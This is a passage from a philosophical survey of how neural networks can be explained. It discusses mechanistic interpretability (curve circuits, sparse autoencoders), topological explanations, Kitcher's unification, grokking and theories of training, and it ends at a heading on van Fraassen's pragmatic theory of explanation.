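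They also warn that activation patching can show that changing some units is sufficient to alter the output, but not that those units are necessary. Suppose two units, u and v, both carry the same signal, and the network outputs the larger of the two. When the signal is 0, setting u to 1 changes the output to 1, but when the signal is 1, setting u to 0 changes nothing because v is still 1. A researcher who ran only the first experiment might call u the only cause of the output. Running both would reveal the backup, though other parts could still produce the same behaviour.

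Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers about the internals of models to estimate how common such overstatement is. About half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They describe this as a pilot study, and the result depends heavily on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes". They treated "encodes" as a causal claim, but grant that the word may sometimes be just the field's usual way of speaking.

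## Explanation by mechanism

A patching experiment can show that certain units in a language model affect whether it refuses a request without showing how the model gets from the request to the refusal. The new mechanists, philosophers who mostly study biology and neuroscience, hold that explaining a phenomenon requires describing the mechanism that produces it. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen call this "explaining why by explaining how".

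### Parts, activities and organisation

Rabiza draws on Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, who wrote in 2000 that a mechanism consists of entities and activities. Entities are parts with properties such as location and structure, and activities are what the parts do to bring about change. A mechanism runs from set-up conditions to termination conditions. What it produces depends on how its parts work together, so listing the parts is not enough to explain it.

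Researchers first specify the phenomenon. They then decompose it into simpler operations, or decompose the system into physical parts, and localise each operation by finding the part that performs it. Some also recompose the mechanism by building a working model from the parts to see whether it produces the phenomenon.

The small network from the previous section, which judges two pairs of objects, shows these steps. The phenomenon is its pattern of "yes" and "no" answers. One can decompose the task into comparing a with b, comparing c with d, and comparing the two results. The units h1 and h2 together perform the first comparison, since h1 + h2 = |a − b|, and h3 and h4 perform the second. To recompose the mechanism, one can write a new program that computes

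y = | |a − b| − |c − d| |

and run it on all sixteen inputs. It gives the same answers as the network, but so does a program that compares a with c and b with d. Recomposition therefore supports a proposed mechanism only weakly unless the intermediate results match as well.

The parts of a mechanism can be mechanisms themselves. Williams and colleagues point out that an account of a brain circuit treats a neuron's firing as a simple activity, but one can also explain the firing by describing ion channels that open and close. Mechanists stop at parts that their field considers unproblematic, which for a neural network are usually addition and multiplication.

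The two-feature model has almost no internal mechanism, since it performs a single addition. Describing that addition explains why the model outputs 1 for the inputs −2 and 3. Explaining why the model is always right also requires describing how X2 disturbs X1 before either number reaches the model. Bechtel advises researchers to look "down, around and up", meaning at the parts, their organisation and the larger system that the mechanism belongs to. One can discover only by looking up that X2 serves as a correction, which the attribution methods left out.

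### Why separate methods may not add up

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) describe most XAI research as a divide-and-conquer strategy. Researchers develop many methods, identify situations in which somebody needs an explanation, and match the two. Kästner and Crook accept that this works for narrow questions. LIME can help people judge which of two classifiers is better, and a counterfactual can show a loan applicant what to change. But neither method explains how the system as a whole turns inputs into outputs, so neither helps much in predicting what it will do in unfamiliar circumstances. Using several methods doesn't solve this if nobody connects their results.

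Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label that said "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A heatmap could highlight the label, but it wouldn't explain why the label counted for more than the fruit. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures and to written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict for other objects. Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine a similar weakness in a system that scans for weapons at an airport. A tester could discover such a weakness with a pen and paper, but would first have to think of the test, and knowing about these neurons suggests it.

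Kästner and Crook propose that researchers study a complex network as biologists study an organism. Nobody designed the organisation that emerged in training, so researchers have to discover it by combining visualisations, measurements and experiments, revising their hypotheses and ruling out alternatives. They argue that mechanistic interpretability differs from the rest of XAI in how it coordinates its methods rather than in the methods themselves, and they call the result a holistic explanation. A global method needn't provide one. For example, a partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output varies with one feature, but not how the model is organised internally.

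This research is slow and expensive, and they concede that it may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high. They are still more optimistic about explaining networks than brains, because researchers know every weight in a network, can repeat any experiment exactly, and can build networks that are easier to study.

### Curves in an image classifier

Kästner and Crook and Rabiza rely on the same main example, a study of the image classifier InceptionV1 by Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues. The study concerns ten neurons in the fifth convolutional layer that seemed to detect curves. (A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image and records where each one finds a match.)

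The team first checked what the neurons respond to using feature visualisation, which generates an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. The resulting images contained curves. The team then tested the neurons on artificial curves to rule out the possibility that they recognised only a limited set of curved objects. *Curve Detectors* reports that the neurons respond to curves of many different radii, largely regardless of colour, brightness and texture, and that they have no meaningful second function.

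The team then sorted the neurons in the first five convolutional layers into families by what they detect, and traced the weights that lead to the curve detectors. The earliest neurons in the circuit detect short edges at particular angles. Later ones combine these into lines and rough curves, which the curve detectors then combine. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but many of its neurons do the same thing at different angles, so a few sentences can describe the algorithm.

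Finally, one of the researchers rebuilt the circuit by hand-setting the weights of an empty network. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that, on artificial curves, the hand-made neurons respond approximately like the natural ones across a range of radii and angles. However, the hand-made version was not robust to colours and textures, so the description leaves out something that the natural circuit does.

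Kästner and Crook consider this recomposition a severe test, meaning one that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. Comparing responses is not such a severe test by itself, because any good curve detector responds to curves, however it works, just as two different algorithms give the same answers about the pairs of objects. The hand-made network shows that the proposed algorithm can produce the responses, while the evidence that InceptionV1 uses this algorithm comes from the weights the team traced. Together they make a strong case.

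The curve circuit study explains only a small part of InceptionV1, which has 22 layers and between five and six million parameters. The circuit contains about 1% of those parameters. Early layers are also the easiest to study because they are close to the image. Even there, researchers using a different technique later found curve detectors that the original study had missed. The study shows that coordinated research can explain a circuit, but this is far from the holistic explanation that Kästner and Crook want. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) similarly observe in *Unboxing the Black Box* that most current research addresses only fragments of the task, such as locating a feature or finding a circuit.

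### Splitting a layer into features

The curve detectors were unusually convenient because each was a single neuron with a single role. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is a poor choice of part for a mechanistic explanation, because knowing that it is active reveals little about what the model is doing. Many researchers suspect that networks represent more features than they have neurons by storing each feature as a pattern across several neurons.

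The later technique that found the extra curve detectors, the sparse autoencoder, is a way to search for these patterns. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the activity of a layer from a large collection of fixed patterns:

a ≈ b + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + … + fm·dm.

Here a is the list of the neurons' activities, b is a constant, each d is a pattern, and each f is the non-negative strength of that pattern on the current input. Training reduces both the reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths, so only a few patterns are active at once. Each pattern is a candidate learned feature.

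An example with two neurons shows the effect of the penalty on the strengths. Suppose the autoencoder has the patterns A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), that b is zero, and that the neurons' activities are (3, 4). A with strength 3 and B with strength 4 rebuild these activities exactly, and so does C alone with strength 5. The strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty favors C. This is right if the network stores a feature as C, but wrong if A and B happened to occur together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the general point that using a sparse autoencoder assumes that few features are active at a time and that they combine by addition. The data alone can't justify these assumptions.

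In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the technique to a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind today's language models. As Rabiza recounts, they trained autoencoders on 8 billion data points and split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who did not know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. In another test, one language model wrote a short description of each feature or neuron, and a second model used the description to predict when it would be active. The predictions were better for features.

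Rabiza presents this as a successful decomposition, which it is in the sense that people can understand the parts better. But these ratings don't show that the model uses the parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that internal activity represents a property, such as being in Hebrew:

- The activity carries information about whether the text is in Hebrew.
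- The model uses this information, so removing it makes the model worse at tasks that depend on it.
- The activity can misrepresent the text. If researchers insert the activity while the model is reading English, the model becomes more likely to treat the English as Hebrew.

The interpretability ratings mostly concern the first condition. Bricken and colleagues also activated features artificially and found that this changed the model's output in predictable ways. This is evidence that the features can affect what the model does, and it partly establishes localisation. The study mostly lacks an account of organisation. A catalogue of 4,000 features doesn't explain how they work together to predict the next word, and the team didn't build a network by hand from them, whereas Cammarata's team did so for curves.

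### Is there one correct set of parts?

The number of features a sparse autoencoder finds depends partly on how many the researcher allows. If the researcher allows more, one feature may split into several narrower ones, as when a feature for legal language becomes separate features for contracts, statutes and court judgments. Rabiza compares this setting to a knob that adjusts the resolution at which researchers view a model. Others consider splitting a serious problem because they hope to find the network's true features.

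Williams and colleagues answer that splitting is a problem only if we assume there is one true set of features. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which are the real parts of an animal. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because biologists can usually say how cells make up an organ. Researchers who find both a broad legal feature and several narrow ones should likewise be able to say how they are related. If the rest of the network responds the same way to contracts and statutes, the broad feature is enough to explain that response. If it responds differently, an explanation that mentions only the broad feature omits something important.

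Ayonrinde and Jaburi put more weight on there being something definite to discover. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations of neural networks that are

- model-level, so they explain the network itself rather than a larger system that includes it;
- ontic, so they refer to real things rather than convenient fictions;
- causal-mechanistic, so they describe each step from cause to effect without gaps; and
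- falsifiable, so evidence could show them to be wrong.

Requiring an explanation to describe a mechanism rules out correlations between internal activity and an output, appeals to general laws, and explanations that give only a component's purpose. The requirement also limits what the field can explain. People usually deal with language models that use tools, write out intermediate reasoning or work with other models, and an account of one network may not explain how the whole system behaves.

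Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network already contains an explanation of its behaviour, in the form of computations over the representations it has learned. Researchers have to extract this explanation. A proposed explanation is faithful to the extent that it gets the intermediate steps right. If it predicts activities s1, s2, … for the successive layers, and the actual activities are x1, x2, …, then

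s_i ≈ x_i at every layer i

for the inputs in question. They contrast this with behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the outputs agree. The program that compares a with c and b with d has behavioural faithfulness to the small network, but its intermediate results don't match the hidden units.

An exact copy of the network would fully satisfy this condition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also want an explanation to compress what it explains in a way that helps people understand it. But a compressed explanation usually describes comparisons, curves or Hebrew text instead of listing the activity of every unit, so someone has to translate between the explanation and that activity before checking whether they match. Sutter and colleagues showed that a sufficiently complicated translation can make almost any algorithm fit. The definition makes clear what researchers are looking for,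 but they still need to restrict the translation.

Saying that the network contains an explanation is also slightly misleading, because it contains a process, and some processes have no short description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that a network may have memorised some answers or may rely on unreliable shortcuts. A faithful explanation would then be a long list of those answers or shortcuts.

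### What behaviour and philosophy can contribute

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability need to study a system's outward behaviour to specify the phenomenon they want to explain, and the system's mistakes can provide evidence about its mechanism. Williams and colleagues therefore consider the common contrast between mechanistic interpretability and the study of behaviour misleading at best. Two algorithms that give identical answers when they work perfectly can fail on different inputs. Suppose a network judges pairs of photographs, and the objects a and b look so similar that it can't reliably tell them apart. If the network compares a with b, it should make more mistakes in these cases, but if it compares a with c and b with d, it need not.

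Williams and colleagues also want philosophers and researchers in mechanistic interpretability to work together. One of their examples is recent work on introspection, a language model's ability to report on its own internal states. Early studies measured only whether a model's statements about itself were accurate. Philosophers pointed out that a model could make accurate statements by drawing on training data about language models in general. In response, Felix Binder and colleagues (2025) compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of a second model trained on the first one's outputs. If the first model predicts itself better, it probably has information about itself that isn't in its outputs.

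Jack Lindsey of Anthropic took a more mechanistic approach the same year, inserting states into a model's internal activity and testing whether the model could report them. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2026) concluded that his results show that models notice interference with their internal states, but not that they have direct access to what the inserted state is about. A mechanism that detects unusual activity could therefore explain the noticing, even if it could not identify the inserted state.

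Research on lying has a similar history. Several teams trained probes to tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true, and one team described this as extracting the model's belief. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes often failed on new kinds of statements. They also argued that internal activity isn't a belief unless the model uses it to guide its behavior. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then collected new data to address the failures and altered the activity to see whether the model's outputs changed. The philosophical objection led to a better experiment, although whether language models have beliefs remains controversial.

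### Are networks really mechanisms?

A strict mechanist might deny that a neural network is a mechanism. Craver requires a complete mechanistic explanation to include every relevant part and activity. But researchers usually study a network as a mathematical object whose neurons are numbers in an array, and a chip that runs the network rarely has one physical component for each neuron.

Rabiza offers two replies. The first, which he borrows from Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver, is that an account of what a system's parts do can be a mechanism sketch, an explanation that omits some structural details. Most people who want to understand a classifier don't need the details of the chip. The second is that a network is a functional mechanism, meaning that its parts count as parts because of what they contribute to the computation. Piccinini says the same about a Turing machine, an imaginary computer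 with a tape and a device that reads and writes symbols on it. One can explain what it computes by describing how these parts work together, even if nobody has built one.

The functional reply is better. Filling in a sketch's missing details is supposed to turn it into a full explanation, but adding the electronics would not clarify how InceptionV1 detects curves. Researchers can change a neuron's value and predict the effect whichever chip runs the network, and this is most of what they need from a part. The electronics matter for some questions, such as why a language model runs slowly on a phone.

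### Too many parts

Kathleen Creel distinguishes three ways a computer program can be transparent. Algorithmic transparency means knowing the high-level rules the program follows. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out those rules, including its components and how they relate. Run transparency means knowing what happened when the program ran on particular hardware with particular data. She doubts that a map of components can provide much structural transparency for a deep network, because the components are so small, simple and numerous.

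Rabiza replies that Creel has neurons in mind, whereas researchers have since found larger and more meaningful units. The curve circuit supports this reply, because a short description replaces about 50,000 parameters. The sparse autoencoder supports it less, because it makes each part easier to understand but replaces 512 parts with more than 4,000. Rabiza also accepts that decomposition doesn't guarantee the other two kinds of transparency. Someone might know what every feature responds to without knowing the overall algorithm, and an analysis of the mathematical model can miss hardware errors.

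Kästner and Crook point out that researchers needn't examine every parameter. The same pattern often recurs many times in a network, software can do some of the searching, and findings about one model may apply to others with a similar design. These are reasonable hopes, but a large language model may still contain too many distinct patterns for people to study.

### Who could understand the explanation?

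Rabiza accepts that a detailed mechanistic explanation may be useless to someone without technical training. He notes that even the evaluation of LIME, a much simpler kind of explanation, relied on computer science graduates. He suggests that mechanists can describe the same system at different levels, with details for developers and a simplified overview for everyone else. This is plausible, but as he acknowledges, researchers still need to test how different groups understand such explanations.

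Kästner and Crook suggest that ordinary people can benefit from an explanation without reading it, since people often trust a technology because they believe that somebody understands it. This works for aircraft, whose passengers rarely know much about engines. Such trust doesn't help a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. A counterfactual is probably more useful to her than a circuit diagram. Kästner and Crook would agree, since they want mechanistic research to add to other methods rather than replace them.

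Some mechanisms may also be impossible for even experts to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if it matters to a model's computation but people could never grasp it. They distinguish alien concepts from unfamiliar ones, which people could learn with effort and a good explanation. The field depends on alien concepts being rare or unimportant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this into a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some class of complexity, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it.

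Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments for the conjecture and do not define the class of complexity, so it is hard to say what would refute it. Kästner and Crook answer the same worry more modestly, by pointing out that scientists often lack the right concepts when they begin to study something and invent new ones. The InceptionV1 researchers did this too, and borrowed the idea of recurring network motifs from systems biology. This is a good reason to keep looking, but successes in the early layers of an image classifier are weak evidence about larger models, whose concepts may be much further from anything people can see.

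### When a system won't come apart

Mechanists also need systems whose parts they can study more or less separately. In a deep network, the effect of one component may depend on so many others that it has no stable role. Kästner and Crook reply that decomposability comes in degrees, that parts can be patterns spread over many neurons, and that only research can settle how decomposable a given network is. They think the evidence strongly suggests that modern networks are decomposable enough for the approach to be valuable.

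They are right that a distributed feature is not in itself an obstacle. If researchers can find a pattern across neurons and change it without disturbing other features, they can treat it as a part. The problem is more serious if no choice of patterns gives parts with stable roles. We can't tell from the published cases how common this is, because researchers tend to choose systems that look manageable and publish the circuits they find. We can learn little about the language model GPT-3, which already had 96 layers and 175 billion parameters in 2020, from ten neurons in an image classifier and one layer of a small language model.

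Rabiza is more cautious than Kästner and Crook on this point. He expects that mechanistic analysis may be limited in practice to small subsystems. Where decomposition is not feasible, he recommends explanations based on the pattern of connections in the whole network, which don't require knowing what each part does.

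## Explanation by network structure and by unification

An infection spreads faster through a town if a few residents have contacts in distant neighbourhoods than if everybody meets only their neighbours. The pattern of contacts explains the speed, even if nobody knows who infected whom. Philosophers call this a topological explanation because it explains a system's behaviour by its structure, usually the pattern of its connections. *Topological explanations of deep neural networks* (Rabiza, 2026) applies this kind of explanation to neural networks.

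### Kostić's four conditions

In mathematics, topology is the study of properties that stretching and bending don't change, such as the number of holes in an object. Network scientists use the word for patterns of connection, such as the average number of steps between two points in a network. Rabiza includes both, and takes his definition from the philosopher Daniel Kostić, in *Topological Explanations*. The fact that a is F topologically explains why b is G if and only if

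- T1: a is F, and F is a topological property;
- T2: b is G, and G is an empirical property;
- T3: if a had been F′ instead of F, b would have been G′ instead of G;
- T4: the fact that a is F answers the question of why b is G.

In the example, a and b are both the town, F is its pattern of contacts and G is the speed of the infection.

T3 resembles Woodward's what-if test, but the dependence need not be causal. When nobody can change the structure and observe the result, Rabiza accepts other evidence, such as a simulation, a well-supported theory or a mathematical proof, but not a correlation alone. For example, a falling barometer reliably precedes a storm, but holding the needle still would not prevent the storm.

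The conditions also give explanation a direction, which Kostić (2020) uses to illustrate his theory in *General theory of topological explanations and explanatory asymmetry*. The speed of the infection can't topologically explain the pattern of contacts, if only because speed isn't a topological property.

### A class in the middle

Rabiza's simplest example comes from a blog post by Chris Olah (2014), in *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*. A network receives one number, x, and has to separate two classes:

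A = [−1/3, 1/3] and B = [−1, −2/3] ∪ [2/3, 1].

Class A is in the middle, with part of B on either side. Suppose each layer has a single sigmoid unit, which computes

σ(wx + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the unit's output always rises with x if w is positive and always falls if w is negative. Passing the result through more units of this kind gives another function that only rises or only falls, so extra layers don't help. When the network compares the final result with a threshold, it puts everything to the left of some point in one class and everything to the right in the other, so it can't separate the middle from both ends.

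Two units in one layer are enough. One switches on above x = −1/2 and the other above x = 1/2. If their weights are large, their outputs are close to 0 or 1:

| x | First unit | Second unit | First minus second | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | A |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | B |

In Rabiza's version of the schema, F stands for having one hidden unit and G for failing to classify the data. For T3, he states that a network with two or more units would classify the data accurately. This is slightly too strong, because training might not find suitable weights. The claim that networks with one unit per layer fail is much more secure, because the argument shows that no choice of weights could succeed, whereas training a thousand such networks without success would show only that those thousand had failed.

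Olah proves a similar result in two dimensions, where A is a disc and B is a ring around it. If every layer has at most two sigmoid units, it either bends the plane without tearing it, which leaves A inside B, or flattens the plane, which mixes some points of A with points of B. Either way, no straight line separates the classes at the end. A third unit solves the problem by lifting the disc out of the ring. (The network with two units still classified 80% of the points correctly, so "failure" here means falling short of complete separation.)

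Rabiza infers from these two cases that networks need at least n + 1 units in the hidden layer to classify n-dimensional data. This is false as a general rule. It requires three units for the two-feature model, but one is enough. The sum x1 + x2 is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, so a single unit that computes σ(x1 + x2) separates them. In other cases n + 1 units are too few. For example, two sigmoid units in a single hidden layer can't classify one-dimensional data that alternate between A and B across ten intervals, because each unit contributes only one rise or fall to the output.

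Olah made the weaker claim that n + 1 units are necessary when one class encloses the other, or when the classes are linked like two rings of a chain. He thought it unlikely that images of cats completely surround images of dogs, but found links of some kind more plausible. Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, study two interlocked rings in three dimensions. The rings' linking number is 1, and it can change only if they pass through each other. Ren and Lim argue that a narrow network of ReLU units (which output zero for negative sums) can't unlink the rings by deforming them and has to fold them instead.

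### Is the number of units a topological property?

The linking number is a standard example of a topological property, but the number of units in a layer is a less obvious one. It is a fact about the network's graph, but so is almost everything else about the network's design. If all these facts counted as topological, nearly any remark about architecture would be a topological explanation.

A better interpretation is that the number of units fixes the dimension of the space in which a layer represents its data. Mathematicians count dimension as a topological property, since no continuous deformation turns a line into a plane. The explanation of the failure then has three parts: the dimension of the hidden space, the position of A between or inside parts of B, and the continuity of the layers. Rabiza's T1 mentions only the number of units, which does not explain the failure without the position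 of A, as the two-feature model shows.

Topology can explain why one unit is enough to separate the classes in that model, but not why the model outputs 1 in the usual case, where x1 = −2 and x2 = 3.

### Friends who play basketball

Rabiza calls an explanation data-driven if it concerns the structure of the data. In one of his examples, a neural network takes a graph of friendships as input and predicts which sport each person will take up. A tool called GNNExplainer searches for the part of the graph that most influenced a prediction. If the prediction for someone is basketball, the tool might pick out a close group of friends who like ball games. The topological explanation is that the person belongs to this group, and that without these friendships the network would not have predicted basketball, or would have given it a much lower probability.

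The original tool estimated influence from gradients, without removing any links. A later version, CF-GNNExplainer, deletes links, runs the neural network again and searches for the smallest deletion that changes the prediction. This is good evidence that the prediction depends on those links, but it's the same kind of evidence that supports any counterfactual explanation, applied here to a graph. The explanation also relies on the friends' interests. If the same people had the same links but all preferred swimming, the neural network would presumably predict something else.

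### Filters that form a loop

Model-driven explanations concern the structure of the network. Rabiza's strongest case is a study by Rickard Brüel Gabrielsson and Gunnar Carlsson of the filters in the first layer of image classifiers. Many of these filters detect edges at different angles. As the angle turns, the filter changes gradually until it returns to its original form, so the filters together form a loop. Networks with a clearer loop tended to do better on new data.

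Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson then tested whether the loop affected performance. They trained otherwise identical networks on handwritten digits and tested them on photographs of house numbers. They fixed the first layer to an ideal loop of edge detectors in some networks and to random filters in others, and in the rest they trained the first layer too. The networks with the ideal loop did substantially better on the photographs.

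Rabiza concludes that introducing the loop is sufficient to improve performance, and he notes that nobody tested the effect of removing a loop that a network had already learned. Another comparison is also missing. The ideal filters formed a loop, but they were also good edge detectors. Meaningless patterns could form a loop with the same topology if one pattern turned gradually into others and back again. Without a comparison to such patterns, the experiment shows that performance depends on the filters but not that it depends on their topology.

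### Correlation and mechanism

Rabiza largely accepts the objection that most of the evidence for topological explanations of networks is correlational. In one study, researchers mapped how a classifier grouped messages from online discussion groups. Messages about atheism and religion formed scattered, overlapping clusters, and the classifier often confused them. Nobody changed the clusters to see whether the mistakes would change, so Rabiza denies that this case meets Kostić's conditions. He calls many such cases "candidate explanations". He adds that experiments are hard to design because changing one topological property usually changes several others.

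Rabiza is less critical of a study of 10,000 randomly connected networks, in which networks with more varied path lengths were more accurate. The researchers didn't vary this property alone, but Rabiza accepts it as an explanation because other research suggests that short paths help training and long ones allow more complex processing. This makes the explanation plausible, but the networks also ranged from 50 to 500 units and from 97 to 4,365 connections, so some of the difference in accuracy may be due to size.

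Another objection is that a topological explanation is either a mechanistic explanation with the details left out or no explanation at all. Kostić calls philosophers who hold such views "mechanistic imperialists" and defends topological explanation as a separate kind. Rabiza replies that some explanations combine topological and mechanistic elements, and that an explanation is topological if the topology is what explains the phenomenon.

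This reply works for the class in the middle. No description of one network's parts would show that every network with one unit per layer must fail, even though a second unit is another part. The reply is less convincing for the loop of filters, which probably help because later layers can build shapes out of edges, and that would be a mechanism.

Olah later moved away from topology and worked on the curve circuits. He wrote in a comment on *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), a post based on his own, that he had got little out of the topological view after ten years of trying and had found much more success with other approaches.

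### Many phenomena from few patterns

Olah's argument explains the failure of countless networks at once. For Philip Kitcher, an argument is explanatory because of this kind of coverage. He held that science advances understanding by deriving descriptions of many phenomena, "using the same patterns of derivation again and again", which reduces the number of facts that people must simply accept.

For Kitcher, a pattern is an argument with blanks and instructions for filling them in. In Newton's mechanics, the blanks are for the masses, positions and velocities of objects, and the same few laws give the orbits of planets, the paths of cannonballs and the tides. According to Prasetya's *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, a set of patterns is more unifying if it covers more phenomena, needs fewer kinds of premises and has stricter instructions. Strictness matters because otherwise a pattern like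 "All F are G, and this is F, so this is G" would count as highly unifying just because anything can go in its blanks.

Unification offers an answer to the problem that the hexed salt example posed for Hempel. "All salt dissolves in water" covers every case that "all hexed salt dissolves in water" covers and many more, so the better set of patterns omits the spell. Similarly, the formula x1 + x2 is preferable to a list of the model's fourteen outputs because one pattern replaces fourteen separate facts.

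Prasetya applies the unificationist account to the network that rates breast density, which Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher had used to argue that complexity never makes anything less explainable. The network's argument pattern is strict, since only the numbers that encode an image can fill its blanks. But the network performs only one task, and deriving its outputs requires a premise for every weight. He concludes that neural networks are not explainable in the unificationist sense.

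Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that a less unifying derivation still explains, but adds less to understanding. They also argue that unification is a standard for whole theories rather than for single explanations. But on the usual reading of Kitcher, only derivations from the most unifying set explain anything, which is how he excludes "this salt dissolved because it was hexed." If derivations from less unifying sets also count, this becomes an explanation again, though a poor one.

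Erasmus and Brunet also argue that machine learning research already unifies, because researchers use gradient descent, the standard training method, on many different networks and can approximate many of them by decision trees. But unification means deriving many results from one set of premises, which takes more than using the same method everywhere. Doctors use thermometers on all their patients, and this doesn't unify the causes of fever. Each decision tree has its own branches, which researchers have to fit to one particular network. Gradient descent is a better example, because it is part of the reason every trained network has the weights it has.

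### Networks that memorise and networks that find the rule

Whether explaining a network requires a premise for every weight may depend on what the network has learned. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, that deep learning systems often understand what they model, but in a weakly unified way. In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn (2026) compares them to a student who passes an arithmetic test by memorising sums, so that knowing 7 + 5 = 12 doesn't help her with 8 + 5.

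Freeborn gives three reasons why such patchworks are the default:

- They are available. Large networks can memorise completely random labels, so they have more than enough capacity to treat each group of examples separately.
- Training finds them early. It proceeds by small adjustments, and networks readily pick up local shortcuts, such as recognising an object by its background.
- They are stable. Once the network gets all its training examples right, the basic training objective gives it no reason to reorganise.

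His main evidence that networks can do better comes from modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 10 + 5 = 3. Researchers trained a transformer on some of the possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right while doing no better than chance on the test pairs. Much later in training, its accuracy on the test pairs suddenly rose to almost 100%, a change known as grokking.

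Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds numbers by combining rotations. On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, so adding 10 and 5 means combining turns of 300 and 150 degrees. The total is 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90 degrees, which is 3 on the clock. This procedure works for all 144 pairs, so a short explanation covers every output. While the network was still memorising, an explanation would have needed close to a separate entry for each training pair.

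Freeborn identifies two conditions that made the change possible. First, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept pushing the network towards simpler solutions after it had memorised the training pairs. Second, there was a simple rule that the network could represent. He adds, more tentatively, that giving the network each number as a single symbol may have helped.

He contrasts this with large language models, for which arithmetic is only a small part of the training text. One analysis found that they use a "bag of heuristics", such as neurons that respond when a number falls within a certain range. This fits his thesis, which he presents as a tendency rather than a law. But the comparison is a weak test, because the two kinds of network differ in size, data, task and how numbers are represented in the input. Developers usually train language models with weight decay too, so weight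 decay alone can't explain the difference. Freeborn thinks language models lack any pressure towards simplicity that is specific to arithmetic, but such pressure is harder to measure than weight decay.

Freeborn also uses it to mediate between Prasetya and his critics, arguing that Prasetya is right about patchwork networks and Erasmus and Brunet are right about networks that have learned a rule. Freeborn admits that the analogy with Kitcher is loose, since Kitcher was writing about the arguments scientists accept, not the internal workings of a machine.

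### Laws of training

Even if individual networks are patchworks, there may be simple laws about how they learn. Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that researchers are starting to find such laws. They call the future theory "learning mechanics" and expect it to relate to mechanistic interpretability roughly as physics relates to biology. However, *Quick Paper Review*, a forum post about their paper, describes pessimism about deep learning theory among both academics and the people who build AI systems.

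Simon and colleagues cite five kinds of progress. Mathematicians can solve some simple cases completely. Networks become easier to analyse in certain limits, such as infinitely wide layers. Simple empirical laws describe some overall quantities. Scaling laws, for example, relate a model's error to its size and the amount of training data. Researchers can separate the effects of some training settings from the rest of the process. And different networks often behave alike or learn similar representations.

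The two-feature model is a case that one can solve completely. Suppose it came from training a model w1·x1 + w2·x2 to make the average squared difference between its output and Y as small as possible. The average of X1² is 5, the average of X2² is 4 and the average of X1·X2 is −4. The error is smallest when

5w1 − 4w2 = 1

−4w1 + 4w2 = 0.

The only solution is w1 = w2 = 1, and gradient descent with small enough steps reaches it from any starting point. The second equation explains why the model uses X2 although X2 is unrelated to Y, because the disturbance cancels only if the two weights are equal. This follows from a general fact about training together with facts about the data. The output 1 for the inputs −2 and 3 then follows from the formula.

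Nobody can do this for a large network. In one sense the law is already known, because the training algorithm specifies exactly how each step changes the weights. Given the starting weights, the training data and their order, one could derive every final weight and so every output. But the derivation would be as long as the training run. Although it would explain the weights, which a printout only lists, it would need even more premises.

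Simon and colleagues want a shorter theory and accept that it has to leave out detail. They are looking mainly for laws about overall quantities and average behaviour, like the gas laws, which give a gas's pressure without tracking each molecule. Such laws could explain why larger models make fewer mistakes, or why separately trained networks come to represent images in similar ways. They could hold even if Freeborn is right that most networks are patchworks inside, just as the gas laws hold although molecules move randomly.

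A law that predicts a network's error rate would usually not explain a single output. Suppose a hospital trains two networks on the same mammograms from different random starting weights. Both reach the predicted error rate, but one rates a certain scan as dense and the other doesn't. The law is compatible with both answers, so a radiologist who wants to know why the first network called the scan dense has to examine that network.

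## Explanation relative to a question, and the use of simplified models

A radiologist who asks why a network classified a scan as dense could be asking several things. She may want to know why the network classified this scan as dense but not last year's scan of the same patient, or why it classified the scan as dense rather than as the next category down. A list of everything that contributed to the output wouldn't show her which part answers her question.

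Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Hempel and his successors had treated explanation as a relation between a theory and a fact. Van Fraassen added a third element, the context in which someone asks the question.

### The parts of a why-question

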